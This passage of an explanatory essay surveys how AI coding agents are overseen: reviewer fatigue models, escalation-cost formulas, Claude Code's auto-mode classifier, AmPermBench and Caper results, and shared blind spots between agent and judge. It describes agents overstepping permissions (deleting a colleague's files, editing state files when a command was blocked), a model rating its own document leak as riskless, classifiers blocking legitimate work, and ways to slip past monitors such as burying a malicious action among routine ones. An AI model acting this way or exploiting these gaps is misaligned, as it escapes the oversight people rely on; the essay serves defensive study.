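| 70% | 30 | 77.8% |
| 90% | 10 | 100% |

If full supervision catches more than 90% of dangerous actions, this trigger cannot match it, however good the reviewer of its flags is. But in Anthropic's measurements, testers had rejected 143 commands in the full set, including 137 of the 937 that the classifier flagged. Reviewers of the flagged commands would have had to reject only six more to match the number rejected under full supervision.

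An inattentive reviewer who can overrule the trigger removes most of its benefit. If these testers had reviewed each command the classifier flagged, and had answered as they did in the study, they would have stopped 137 dangerous commands. The classifier stopped 937 by blocking the commands itself.

The radiologists' results show how much more a more attentive reviewer could catch. Suppose the company's reviewers catch 70% of the dangerous actions they see when danger is rare and 88% when it is common. Under full supervision, they miss 30 of the 100 dangerous actions. Under supervision by exception, they see only the 90 that are flagged and catch 88% of those, or about 79. About 21 get through, including the 10 that nobody sees.

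But the 88% came from a session in which half of the cases were positive, whereas only 90 of the company's 10,089 monthly flags (0.9%) are real dangers. That is 89 times the share among all actions, but about as low as the prevalence at which Wolfe's subjects and Evans's radiologists missed 30% of positive cases. For half of the flags to be dangerous, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1% to about 0.009%. After a hundred false alarms, a reviewer may also stop treating a flag as a warning.

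Reviewing only flags can still tire the reviewer. One person handling all the flags over 20 working days would judge about 504 a day and, at 30 seconds each, would finish the fiftieth after 25 minutes. Under full supervision, each of the 52 reviewers would judge 960 actions a day and see a truly dangerous one about twice a month. The single reviewer of flags would see four or five dangerous actions a day, which should help, but would have seen less of what the agent did beforehand. Nobody has measured c_all and c_flag for the same reviewers and the same agent, so the size of the improvement is unknown.

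### A model of a tiring reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, models a reviewer whose reliability depends on the number of actions already reviewed, ℓ:

r(ℓ) = max(r_min, 1 − slope × max(0, ℓ − C))

Here r is the chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action, and C is the number of actions they can review before tiring. Turan sets the slope to 0.02 and the minimum, r_min, to 0.2. A reviewer with C = 25 therefore catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews. The chance then falls by two percentage points with each further review, reaching the minimum of 20% at the 65th.

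Turan applied the model to 125 agent actions, chosen to include many difficult cases. A language model gave most of them a risk score from 0 to 100, and fixed rules scored the clear cases. Every action above a threshold went to the simulated reviewer. Lowering the threshold sends more actions to review, so fewer dangerous ones run without review, but the reviewer tires and approves more of the dangerous ones that arrive late. The least danger got through when the reviewer saw about two-thirds of the actions.

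| Reviewer's capacity, C | Share escalated at the best threshold | Danger let through at that threshold | Danger let through if the reviewer sees everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

An attacker could exploit such a reviewer by burying one malicious action among many routine ones. Suppose there are 50 routine actions, the trigger escalates 88% of them, and the reviewer's capacity is 25. The malicious action is the 45th review, 20 beyond capacity. By then the reviewer's reliability has fallen to 60%, so the attack succeeds 40% of the time. If the trigger escalates only 26% of routine actions, the attack keeps failing until there are about 100 routine actions.

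Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from people, and calls the result a consequence of the model. If reliability falls steeply enough as workload rises, some limit on escalation will be best. The figures of 64% and 72% are also specific to this set of actions, 83 of which count as dangerous. Where one action in 10,000 is dangerous, escalating two-thirds of all actions would exhaust any reviewer.

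Anthropic's testers provide a rough check on Turan's reviewer. The testers' catch rate fell from 17% to 5% as the number of prompts grew. Turan's reviewer starts at 100% and, with a capacity of 25, still catches half of the dangerous actions at the 50th review. The test results give some support to the general shape of the decline, but Turan's catch rates look far too optimistic for people who click through prompts.

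What counts as an error is also somewhat uncertain. Turan had a language model label the same 125 actions in the roles of three reviewers. The "cautious" reviewer called 45 of them safe, and the "pragmatic" one called 87 safe. If human experts disagree as much, a reviewer's catch rate will depend partly on whose judgement sets the standard.

Turan credits the idea of a reviewer who tires to Zhang and colleagues. Their work belongs to a field called learning to defer, in which a program learns when to decide a case itself and when to hand it to a person. Most earlier methods assumed that the person's accuracy never changes. Zhang and colleagues let it rise during a warm-up and then decline. If n is the number of cases the person has handled and L the length of the session, accuracy w is:

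w(n) = w_start + (w_peak − w_start) × (n / aL)², until n = aL

w(n) = w_base + (w_peak − w_base) / (1 + exp[k(n − bL)]), after that

The constants a and b set when accuracy peaks and when its decline is half complete, and k sets how steep the decline is. In one example, accuracy starts at 90%, reaches 100% a twentieth of the way through the session and eventually falls towards 70%. Only cases given to the reviewer add to the workload, and the reviewer recovers fully between sessions.

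Working with the simulated person, a program that accounted for the workload made more accurate decisions than earlier methods did. Zhang and colleagues drew the shape of the curve from research into mental fatigue, but they too simulated the human answers, in image classification tasks. Neither model is based on measurements of people reviewing an agent's actions.

### Helping reviewers do better

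In a position paper, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi collect six groups of measures that might keep reviewers effective: making them stop and think, choosing which decisions they review, monitoring how well they review, training them, limiting their workload, and designing the role so that careful work is rewarded. They take many of the measures from research on other kinds of automation and propose a few new ones, but test none of them on agents.

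To make reviewers think, a system could ask them to record their own judgement before they see the agent's recommendation, or to name the assumption on which an approval rests. The evidence on slowing people down is mixed. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) lists several interventions that failed to eliminate the low-prevalence effect in visual search, including forcing people to wait before answering and showing them which parts of the display they had not yet looked at. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may also dislike systems that stop them from relying too heavily on AI.

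Giving the reviewer fewer, larger decisions might work better. An agent could finish a unit of work, software could check whatever requires no judgement, and the reviewer could then see all the changes together. The 39% rejection rate for plans suggests that people do engage with decisions of this size. But the commands that produced the changes have already run by the time the reviewer sees them, so batch review suits work that is easy to undo.

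The best-tested remedy is to plant known cases so that danger seems less rare. These cases can also be used to measure reviewers' performance. Becker and colleagues asked 102 students to find a letter T among Ls, with a T present in 10% of 250 searches. Some students also got a block of 50 extra searches with feedback, and half of those searches contained a T. For the others, the 50 extra searches were scattered among the ordinary ones and all contained a T. Both versions helped students find more of the Ts in the ordinary searches without increasing false alarms. Students also searched longer before giving up, for an average of 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76.

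In a second experiment, the students looked for two letters, and the benefit for each letter depended on how often it appeared in the planted cases. Planted database deletions might therefore do little to help a reviewer notice a leaked password. Later experiments suggested that the planted cases helped by making targets seem more common, and that the feedback mattered less.

Planting fake dangers on that scale would add 27 hours of review a month for the example company. The scattered version of the students' experiment raised the share of searches with a target from 10% to 25%. To reach 25% among its flags, the company would have to add about 3,240 fake dangers a month to the 90 real ones. It could plant fewer, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the benefit would remain.

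Other results are less encouraging. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that an earlier group tried seven remedies, and only bursts of frequent targets with feedback improved detection, but they also increased false alarms. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that planted cases did no better than having two people read each image. Becker and colleagues describe the evidence on second readers as inconclusive. If two people each caught 13.6% of dangerous commands and their errors were independent, together they would catch only 25%.

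Incentives may help. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports gains from motivating people and from giving them misleading feedback about their performance. Mitchell and colleagues recommend rewarding careful scrutiny instead of output, and choosing reviewers who don't benefit from an approval. A developer who supervises their own coding agent does benefit, because every rejection delays their work.

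Organisations could also watch for signs that a reviewer is tiring, such as approvals that get faster while the actions get more complex, and respond with a break or a change of task. Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers could use such data for workplace surveillance. The decline among Anthropic's testers gives some reason to limit how many prompts a person answers in a row, though that experiment did not test whether a break restores a reviewer's catch rate. To keep each reviewer to about 50 flags a day, the example company would need ten people, each working for about 25 minutes. The total labour would stay at 84 hours a month.

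## How the system decides which actions to flag

A review pays for itself when the harm it prevents, on average, exceeds its cost. Let q be the estimated probability that an action is dangerous, L the loss if a dangerous action runs, k the cost of one review and c the reviewer's catch rate. Running the action without review has an expected cost of qL. A review costs k, and the reviewer still lets a dangerous action through with probability 1 − c, so the expected cost is k + q(1 − c)L. The system should therefore escalate when

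k + q(1 − c)L < qL, which simplifies to q > k/(cL)

Thirty seconds of work by a reviewer who earns $120 an hour costs $1. If a dangerous action would cost $100,000 and the reviewer catches half of the dangerous actions flagged, flagging an action is worth the $1 when its probability of being dangerous is above 1/(0.5 × 100,000), or 1 in 50,000.

At the example company, one action in 10,000 is dangerous, so the average action's risk is five times this threshold. If the company could not tell which actions were riskier, it would do best to review them all, since $1 million of reviews a month would prevent $5 million of damage. A trigger saves money by identifying actions much safer than average, which can skip review.

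| Cost of a review, k | Loss, L | Catch rate, c | Escalate if q is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $100 | 50% | 1 in 50 |
| $1 | $10,000 | 50% | 1 in 5,000 |
| $1 | $100,000 | 50% | 1 in 50,000 |
| $1 | $100,000 | 13.6% | 1 in 13,600 |
| $21 | $100,000 | 50% | 1 in 2,381 |

The 13.6% is the catch rate of Anthropic's testers. A worse reviewer raises the threshold, because each review achieves less. The $21 includes ten minutes for the reviewer to recover from the interruption.

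The formula holds k and c fixed, so it leads to too many escalations when reviewers tire. It also leaves out the loss from rejecting harmless actions by mistake.

The trigger's estimates of q, the probability that an action is dangerous, also have to be calibrated. Among actions it rates at 1 in 50,000, about one in 50,000 should be dangerous, and checking that directly would take hundreds of thousands of labelled actions. A company can avoid this check by ranking actions by estimated q and escalating as many of the highest-ranked as its reviewers can handle, or by using statistical methods that certify a threshold from labelled examples.

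### Risk and coverage

In 1970, the engineer C. K. Chow analysed a similar choice for pattern-recognition machines that can decline to answer when they are too likely to be wrong (the reject option). If declining carries a loss of k and an error a loss of L, the machine should decline whenever the chance of an error exceeds k/L. The escalation rule is the same when the reviewer is perfect (c = 1).

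*CASEL* (Zhang, Shen and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to agents that use tools. In the paper, *coverage* is the share of actions that run directly, and *selective risk* is the average loss per directly executed action. The risk-coverage curve plots selective risk against coverage as more actions run directly, in order from the lowest risk score to the highest.

At 100% coverage every action runs, so every score gives the same risk. A random score gives a flat risk curve, while a good score keeps the curve low until coverage nears 100%, because the dangerous actions come last.

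Suppose each of the company's 100 monthly dangerous actions would cost $100,000. With no review, the average loss is $10 per action. The trigger from the earlier example, which misses 10% of dangerous actions and flags 1% of harmless ones, leaves 989,911 actions unreviewed, 10 of them dangerous. The average loss per unreviewed action falls to about $1.01, at 99% coverage. Reviewing a random 1% of actions instead would have left that average at $10.

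The curve averages over every unreviewed action, so the threshold can't be read directly from it. Here, the average unflagged action has about a 1 in 99,000 chance of being dangerous, but those that were almost flagged may be far riskier. The company should keep escalating actions until the riskiest one left has a chance of being dangerous below k/(cL).

### Ranking by probability and consequence

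Multiplying both sides of the rule by L gives qL > k/c, so if all reviews cost the same and are equally effective, the system should rank actions by probability times loss. An agent may be equally unsure about a file search and a bank transfer, but a mistake in the transfer would cause a much larger loss.

Zhang and colleagues tested this in 20 simulation runs, each with 6,000 tasks of 20 actions. Of these actions, 58% only read information, 28% made reversible changes and 14% made irreversible ones. The program had noisy estimates of how likely each action was to fail and how much harm a failure would do. It gave the highest-ranked actions the strongest safeguard available: a sandbox for reversible changes, human approval for serious irreversible ones, and an automated check for the rest. Every method used the same amount of computing.

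| Ranking | Tasks with a seriously harmful failure | Average harm per task | Actions sent to a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure | 14.75% | 0.184 | 6.9% |
| Consequence of failure | 4.38% | 0.136 | 13.8% |
| Probability × consequence | 5.82% | 0.120 | 12.6% |
| CASEL's full rule | 7.02% | 0.123 | 8.7% |

CASEL's full rule compares the cost of each safeguard with the harm it should prevent, much like the escalation formula but with more options. It did about as well as ranking by the product and required 30% fewer human approvals.

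Ranking actions by the product of probability and consequence did better than ranking them by uncertainty, partly because it sent more actions to a person. The risk-coverage curve removes that difference because it depends only on the order of the actions. Averaged over coverage from 10% to 100%, the product had 49% lower selective risk than probability alone but only 10% lower than consequence alone, so most of the benefit came from knowing how much damage an action could do.

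The simulation assumes that human approval eliminates 96% of failures, but Anthropic's testers caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. When Zhang and colleagues halved the effectiveness of every safeguard, 21.0% of tasks had a seriously harmful failure under CASEL and 24.3% under uncertainty ranking. CASEL still did better, but the gap shrank from nearly eight percentage points to about three.

### What the trigger looks at

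A fixed list of action types crudely ranks actions by consequence. For example, it might allow file reads, require approval for payments and forbid deleting a database. According to Anthropic's documentation, Claude Code runs its classifier only after applying any rules that deny an action or require the user's approval, so a user can block an action whatever the classifier would have decided. Lists are predictable and take little compute to check, but an action's type is often a poor guide to its effect.

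*Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a command that clears old build files and rebuilds a program. A file in the project defines what "clear" means, so the same command deletes a folder of temporary files in one project and the source code and its whole history in another.

The agent's own assessment is another possible signal. An agent knows what it was trying to do, but it can be confident and wrong, especially when it oversteps out of zeal. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, found that models also judge their own actions too leniently. They asked ten models to rate actions either in a fresh conversation or right after taking them. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of leaking confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 in a fresh conversation, but 0 right after leaking them itself.

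The bias also made the ratings less informative. In a programming test, a model rating code in a fresh conversation scored a correct piece above a faulty one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the model rated its code in its next message, and to 89% when it wrote and rated the code in the same message. More reasoning did not consistently help. Telling a model that it had written the code did not produce the effect by itself, and code from another model or a person produced little or no effect. A developer who tests self-assessment on a fixed set of examples will therefore overestimate how well it works in use. Asking for the rating in a new conversation avoids much of the problem.

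An anomaly score measures how far an action departs from what the agent usually does. It automates the work of Taylor's assistant, who marked departures from past averages. It needs no examples of dangerous actions, so it could flag the kind of unfamiliar position that defeated the Road Runner Blocker. But unusual actions are often harmless, and dangerous ones can look ordinary, like the loyalty form that combined customers' identities with their purchases. If the company flagged the most unusual 1% of actions, and dangerous actions were no more unusual than others, it would get 10,000 flags and catch one in 100 dangerous actions.

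Unlike a list or an anomaly score, a second model can check an action against the user's request, but it may not be able to predict what the action will do. Caper, a system built by Wu and colleagues, first runs each command in a sealed copy of the workspace. It records which files changed, which secrets the command read and which network connections it attempted. A model then reads a short report of these effects and decides whether to keep the result or undo it.

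To test this, the researchers hid harmful code in a tool that the user had asked the agent to run. Each of the 102 dangerous tasks had a harmless twin with the same request and command.

| What decided | Dangerous tasks that ended in harm | Harmless twins blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.6% | – |
| Rules, with a model for unclear cases | 69.6% | 2.0% |
| Claude Code's auto mode | 62.7% | 3.9% |
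| A model reading the whole dialogue | 17.6% | 61.8% |
| The same model, also predicting the effects | 3.9% | 61.8% |
| The same model, shown the observed effects | 7.8% | 1.0% |

Without the report of observed effects, the model could prevent most of the harm only by also blocking most of the matching harmless actions. It treated nearly every action as suspicious when it had to predict the effects, but it could distinguish harmful actions from harmless ones when it observed them. The auto mode result comes from Claude Code's program with an OpenAI model as the classifier, so it doesn't measure the version that customers use.

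These tasks suit Caper because reading the command does not reveal the danger. On a broader set of 682 tasks, 19.7% ended in harm with no approval step, 14.8% to 18.8% with approvers that read only text, and 6.7% with Caper. Running the command in a sandbox first added about half a second to each command Caper allowed. But a sandbox cannot undo an email or a payment, so Caper switches off the network during the test run. Malicious code could also behave harmlessly until it detects that it has left the sandbox.

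### Judging an action, a plan or a whole run

The trigger can judge one action at a time, a plan before any of it runs, or a complete run. A larger unit is more likely to contain a dangerous action. Suppose the company's agents complete 10,000 runs a month, each with 100 actions. If the dangerous actions are scattered at random, about 1% of runs contain one. A judge that detects 90% of these runs and wrongly flags 1% of the others would raise about 90 correct flags and 99 false alarms. Nearly half of its flags would be correct, compared with one in 112 for single actions.

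The reviewer would not necessarily save time, because reading all 189 flagged runs, at 100 actions each, would mean reading 18,900 actions, almost twice as many as before. It is also much harder to build a judge of whole runs with the same error rate as a judge of single actions. If a classifier wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions, and its errors are independent, it will wrongly flag at least one action in 63% of harmless 100-action runs. Anthropic reports that at Gusto, a payroll software company that uses Claude Code, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions.

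Many systems judge each action in light of earlier ones, because checking only the plan or the finished run leaves the commands in between unchecked, as happens with Devin. Claude Code's auto mode treats a chain of joined commands as one action. When an agent delegates work to another, auto mode checks the assignment first, because the second agent would otherwise treat it as the user's request. When the work comes back, auto mode checks the second agent's full history and attaches a warning if something looks wrong.

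The system can also take the whole run into account by giving it a risk budget. Zhang and colleagues added up the estimated risk of the actions that ran directly and required safeguards for the rest once the total reached a limit. With the same amount of computing, this method raised the share of tasks with a seriously harmful failure from 7.02% to 11.82%. Once an agent had used up its budget, the system used its safeguards on low-risk actions late in the task.

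### Claude Code's auto mode

Auto mode combines a fixed list with a second model. As Anthropic described it in March 2026, an action passes through these steps:

1. The fixed list lets reads, searches, edits inside the project and anything covered by a narrow user rule run at once. Auto mode suspends broader rules, such as one that allows any Python command, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.
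2. Everything else goes to a fast filter, a language model that answers only "yes" or "no" to whether it should block the action. Its instructions tell it to block if in doubt.
3. If the filter flags the action, the same model considers it again, this time reasoning before it decides.

In both stages, the model first compares the action with more than twenty rules about what to block, such as destroying data, weakening security or skipping a review. It then checks a short list of exceptions, and finally whether the user authorised the action. The instructions are strict about authorisation. For example, a request to clean up branches does not authorise deleting a batch of them.

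The classifier reads the user's messages and the agent's actions. It doesn't see the agent's explanations, so the agent can't use them to persuade it to make a bad decision. It also doesn't see the results of the agent's actions, which protects it from hostile instructions in web pages and files. A separate program scans for those instructions. But without the results, if an agent cancels job "abc123", the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up that ID or made it up.

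More context might not have helped, because the classifier did worse on real cases of overstepping when Anthropic included the explanations and results. *No One Monitor Fits All*, which compared five monitoring strategies across five models, likewise found that an agent's reasoning could mislead its judge. It also found that no strategy was best for every model.

Anthropic measured the errors of each stage:

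| | Fast filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms on 10,000 real actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses on 52 real overeager actions | 6.6% | 17% |
| Misses on 1,000 synthetic data leaks | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage can only remove flags, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses. If all of the example company's million actions went through this classifier and a person reviewed every flag, adding the reasoning stage would remove about 81,000 false alarms and let about ten more dangerous actions run unflagged, or one for every 7,800 reviews saved. At $1 a review and a catch rate of 50%, the escalation formula shows that the reasoning stage is worth having if a dangerous action costs less than about $15,600. Above that, the company should review everything the filter flags, provided its reviewers could stay alert through 85,000 flags a month.

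The 17% miss rate is about nine cases out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified a dangerous action, such as overwriting shared history or deleting something, but wrongly treated it as approved by the user. In one example, the user had asked the agent to "clean up the PR" (pull request) but had not mentioned overwriting history. Rewording the classifier's instructions did not fix this without causing worse problems elsewhere.

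Auto mode blocks first and asks the user only after repeated blocks, so a false alarm usually leads to just one retry. This makes k small and justifies blocking at a much lower q than a company would use for human review. False alarms are unlikely to be independent, because an agent with a legitimate but suspicious-looking task will keep running into the same objection. Three in a row are therefore probably not as rare as they would be if each had an independent 0.4% chance. When auto mode asks the user, the agent may be overstepping repeatedly, or the classifier may keep flagging legitimate actions.

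Later tests used attacks designed to get past the classifier. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic then gave the classifier more information, such as whether a repository is public and whether a command would discard unsaved work. The miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks Anthropic had not seen, the improved classifier caught about half of those the earlier version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the earlier version had caught. Anthropic warns that the 7% does not apply to ordinary use. It also made some actions, such as sending secrets outside the organisation, impossible to approve in auto mode.

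In another test, commissioned by Anthropic, Trajectory Labs made 720 attempts to hijack an agent in auto mode through planted instructions, and none succeeded. But only 0.09% of attempts succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with no permission checks, so the test shows little about what the classifier adds. The classifier's errors now affect more people because newer versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan, according to *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026).

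### The AmPermBench stress test

In an independent test, auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have stopped. For *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) wrote AmPermBench, a set of 128 requests for routine operations work, such as restarting services and deleting old files. The purpose of each request was clear, but it left open exactly which items the agent could touch or how much risk was acceptable. The researchers then checked 253 actions that changed something against an answer key.

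Some misses came from the fixed list. Of the 253 actions, 36.8% were edits to files inside the project, which never reached the classifier. When the usual command for a job was unavailable, agents often got the same result by editing the file that recorded the system's state. In the clean-up tasks, where this happened most, auto mode missed 92.9% of the forbidden actions.

Of the 160 actions the classifier did check, it still missed 70.3% of the forbidden ones and blocked 31.9% of the permitted ones. The unchecked edits therefore account for only about 11 percentage points of the 81% miss rate. The rest of the difference from Anthropic's 17% comes mainly from the kind of request, and Ji and colleagues say the two figures do not contradict each other.

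In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found what made these requests hard by giving the same 128 tasks to newer versions of Claude Code and two other coding agents, Codex and Qwen Code. One request asked the agent to delete old files for a range of support tickets, without saying whose files. The answer key allowed deleting only the user's own files, but the agent proposed deleting a colleague's, and the checker approved it.

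Of the 143 forbidden actions that the agents proposed, 132 broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read. The checkers lacked information that would have led a fully informed reviewer to reject these actions. The researchers then added one sentence to each request, stating which environment, owner and component the agent could touch, and had the checkers judge the same actions again.

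| | Misses, original request | Misses, with limits stated | False alarms, original request | False alarms, with limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

These figures come from repeat judgements, so they differ slightly from the first run, in which the checkers missed 54%, 93% and 80%. Claude Code's figures are based on only 24 forbidden actions. They also cover only actions that reached the checker, so they are comparable with Ji and colleagues' 70.3%, not the 81%.

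Stronger models did not solve the problem of missed forbidden actions. Codex's checker missed 77 of 84 with its usual model and 82 with a stronger one. Claude Code's misses fell from 10 of 24 to 1, but only because the stronger model refused to answer at the reasoning stage and the program treats a refusal as a block. With the stronger model, Claude Code also blocked far more legitimate work.

Information about the items, such as who owned them, helped only when the checker was also given the limits. When nine models took the same test, their average miss rate was 58% with the original requests and 62% when they were also given the results of earlier commands. Stating the limits lowered the rate to 9%, and adding the results lowered it further to 2%. A command to cancel a job may contain only a number, so a checker that has been told whose jobs are off limits still needs to find out who owns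 that job.

Codex's checker rates how well the user authorised an action and how much harm it could do. In one run with the limits stated, it correctly rated 30 medium-risk actions as poorly authorised but still approved 16 of them, usually because the effects seemed small or reversible.

The added sentence also changed what the agents did. When they repeated all the tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no forbidden actions in 384 attempts. Stating the limits lowered the base rate, the miss rate and the false-alarm rate. But Yang and colleagues took their sentences from the answer key, so the limits were always correct and complete. A user who writes them by hand will forget some.

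### When the judge shares the agent's blind spots

A second model is less useful as a trigger if it makes the same mistakes as the agent. Suppose an agent faces many tempting but dangerous actions and wrongly considers 10% of them safe, while a second model wrongly considers 5% of them safe. The agent proposes only the actions it considers safe, so the second model's usefulness depends on how many of that 10% it also considers safe.

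Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula for how often both are wrong. If e₁ and e₂ are the two error rates and ρ is the correlation between the errors, then

share both get wrong = e₁e₂ + ρ√[e₁(1 − e₁)e₂(1 − e₂)]

If the two models' errors are independent (ρ = 0), both accept 0.5% of the dangerous actions, so the judge misses 5% of those the agent proposes. At the other extreme, the judge errs only where the agent does, so both accept 5% and the judge misses half of the agent's dangerous proposals. Gorbett and colleagues measured an average correlation of 0.25 for written answers. At that correlation, both models accept about 2.1% of the dangerous actions, and the judge misses 21% of the agent's dangerous proposals, about four times its overall error rate.

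If researchers write the dangerous commands themselves, they will measure a figure closer to the 5% than the 21%. Anthropic's results fit this pattern. Its classifier missed 5.7% of synthetic leaks and 11% of planted commands, but 17% of the dangerous actions Claude had actually attempted. This is weak evidence of a shared blind spot, because there were only 52 real cases and they may have been harder.

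Choosing a judge from another company may help less than expected. Gorbett and colleagues compared 15 models from five families on simple factual claims, using classifiers that read the models' internal activity. Pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another type of classifier, that share rose slightly, from 8.4% to 8.9%. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of pair matters much more than whether the two models come from the same family.

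Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how far models' mistakes overlap beyond what chance would produce. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions even if their errors are independent, so high raw agreement is weak evidence that they make the same mistakes. After correcting for chance agreement, the researchers found that models used as judges gave higher marks to models that made similar mistakes, even when they controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a larger Llama model 67%, although on a multiple-choice version of the test the Qwen model scored 41% and the Llama model 51%.

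They also compared 130 models and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes, even when they came from different developers. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) also reports that errors are more correlated among accurate models, and among models that share a developer or a basic design. Using a different kind of automated judge may not avoid the problem. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) tested two specialised decision models for grading work and found that their errors were also correlated with those of language models.

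These studies all used questions, factual claims or graded work, so the correlation between an agent and the judge model that checks its actions remains uncertain. If it is substantial, a company will gain more from giving the judge information that the agent lacked than from switching to another brand of judge. Examples of such information include Caper's report of what a command actually did and a list of whose files the agent may delete.

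## Agents that ask for help when unsure

An external trigger can flag an agent's actions for review, but an agent can also decide for itself when to stop and ask for help. Learning theorists have proved results about how much help such an agent needs to be safe. In their models, the agent asks a *mentor*, who shows it what to do rather than approving or rejecting an action it has proposed.

### When one mistake is final

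Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, describe an agent that works for T steps. At each step it observes an input, which is a description of its situation. It then either chooses an action or queries the mentor and does what the mentor would do. Each action has a payoff, μ, which is the probability of avoiding catastrophe at that step if none has happened yet. A catastrophe here means any irreparable harm, such as a serious medical error. The chance of avoiding catastrophe altogether is the product of the payoffs:

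μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T

The agent's *regret* is the mentor's product minus the agent's product. A regret of 0 means the agent is as safe as the mentor, and a regret of 1 means the agent is certain to cause a catastrophe that the mentor would certainly have avoided.

The agent never observes the payoffs, because people can see whether a disaster happened but not how probable it was. It learns only from the mentor's answers. Plaut and colleagues want both the regret and the share of steps on which the agent queries the mentor to approach zero as T grows.

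Most learning theory aims for a low average error, which is enough when an agent can recover from its mistakes but not when one mistake can be catastrophic. An agent with a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophe per step has a low average error, but its chance of getting through a million steps without a catastrophe is only about 1 in 22,000. To keep the total risk over those steps at 1%, the chance per step would have to be about 1 in 100 million.

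### Why a few questions may not be enough

An agent that asks for help only some of the time has to use the mentor's answers in new situations. Plaut and colleagues therefore assume *local generalization*: the mentor's action for one input is nearly as safe for a similar input. Using the answer for one input on another lowers the chance of avoiding catastrophe by at most L times the distance between the two inputs, where L is a constant.

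They first show that, even with this assumption, the worst-case regret of any algorithm goes to 1 if the share of steps with a query goes to zero as T grows. For every such algorithm, there are environments where the mentor is perfectly safe but the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

In the proof's example, each input is a random number between 0 and 1, and the agent has two possible actions. Plaut and colleagues divide the line from 0 to 1 into equal sections. In each section, one action is safe and the other is slightly risky. The safe action varies arbitrarily between sections, so the mentor's answer in one section gives no information about the next. The risky action is most dangerous in the middle of a section and harmless at the edges, so the safe action can change from one section to the next without violating local generalization.

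Suppose there are a million steps and 10,000 sections, and L is 1. An agent that makes 1,000 queries learns the safe action in at most 1,000 sections. In the other 9,000 it has to guess, so it chooses wrongly on about 450,000 steps. Each wrong choice has an average 1 in 40,000 chance of causing a catastrophe, so the agent would cause about 11 catastrophes on average if it could continue after each one. Its chance of avoiding catastrophe entirely is about 1 in 77,000.

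With a million sections, the agent would know even less, but each mistake would be so minor that the agent would have about a 78% chance of surviving even if it chose wrongly every time. The proof therefore uses many more sections than queries but many fewer sections than steps. The agent fails even if it knows L and all the inputs in advance.

This environment resembles a file store with 10,000 folders, each with its own deletion rule. Real work is usually more regular. The theorem shows that an agent that asks few questions can't guarantee safety unless the mentor's behaviour follows a pattern the agent can learn from a few answers.

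### An algorithm that asks when a situation is unfamiliar

Plaut and colleagues' positive result assumes that the agent knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, and that this class is simple enough to learn. For example, if the mentor rejects every payment above some limit, the agent only has to find that limit, and each answer from the mentor narrows the range of possible values.

The VC dimension of a policy class is a standard measure of how hard the class is to learn. It is the largest number of inputs for which the class contains a policy matching every possible pattern of answers. The payment rule has a VC dimension of 1, but in the environment from the impossibility proof the VC dimension equals the number of sections, which grows without limit. The positive result requires a finite VC dimension. It also requires that the inputs not be too concentrated in one small region,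 since an adversary could otherwise keep choosing payments right beside the unknown limit. A stricter condition, finite Littlestone dimension, removes this restriction on the inputs.

At each step the algorithm does the following:

1. With a small fixed probability, it queries the mentor and reduces the weight it gives to policies that would have acted differently.
2. Otherwise it picks a policy at random, favouring those with more weight, and notes the action that policy recommends.
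3. It searches its record of the mentor's answers for the most similar input at which the mentor took that same action. If even that input is too far away, it asks the mentor. If not, it acts.

The random queries limit how often the agent acts differently from the mentor. The distance check limits the harm from each such mistake, because the mentor took the same action in a similar situation. With the right settings, the number of mistakes multiplied by the harm from each goes to zero as T grows, and so does the share of steps on which the agent asks the mentor for help.

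### How many questions the guarantee allows

The number of queries grows no faster than about T^((4n+1)/(4n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions, or separate quantities, needed to describe an input. The full bound includes a logarithm and several constants. Ignoring those, for T = 1,000,000:

One dimension: 1,000,000^(5/6) = 100,000 queries

Ten dimensions: 1,000,000^(41/42) ≈ 720,000 queries

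*Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) lowered the exponent to (2n+1)/(2n+2). The table applies both bounds to the example company's million actions a month, at 30 seconds per answer.

| Dimensions | Queries, 2024 bound | Mentor hours | Queries, 2025 bound | Mentor hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100,000 | 833 | 32,000 | 264 |
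| 2 | 251,000 | 2,093 | 100,000 | 833 |
| 5 | 534,000 | 4,447 | 316,000 | 2,635 |
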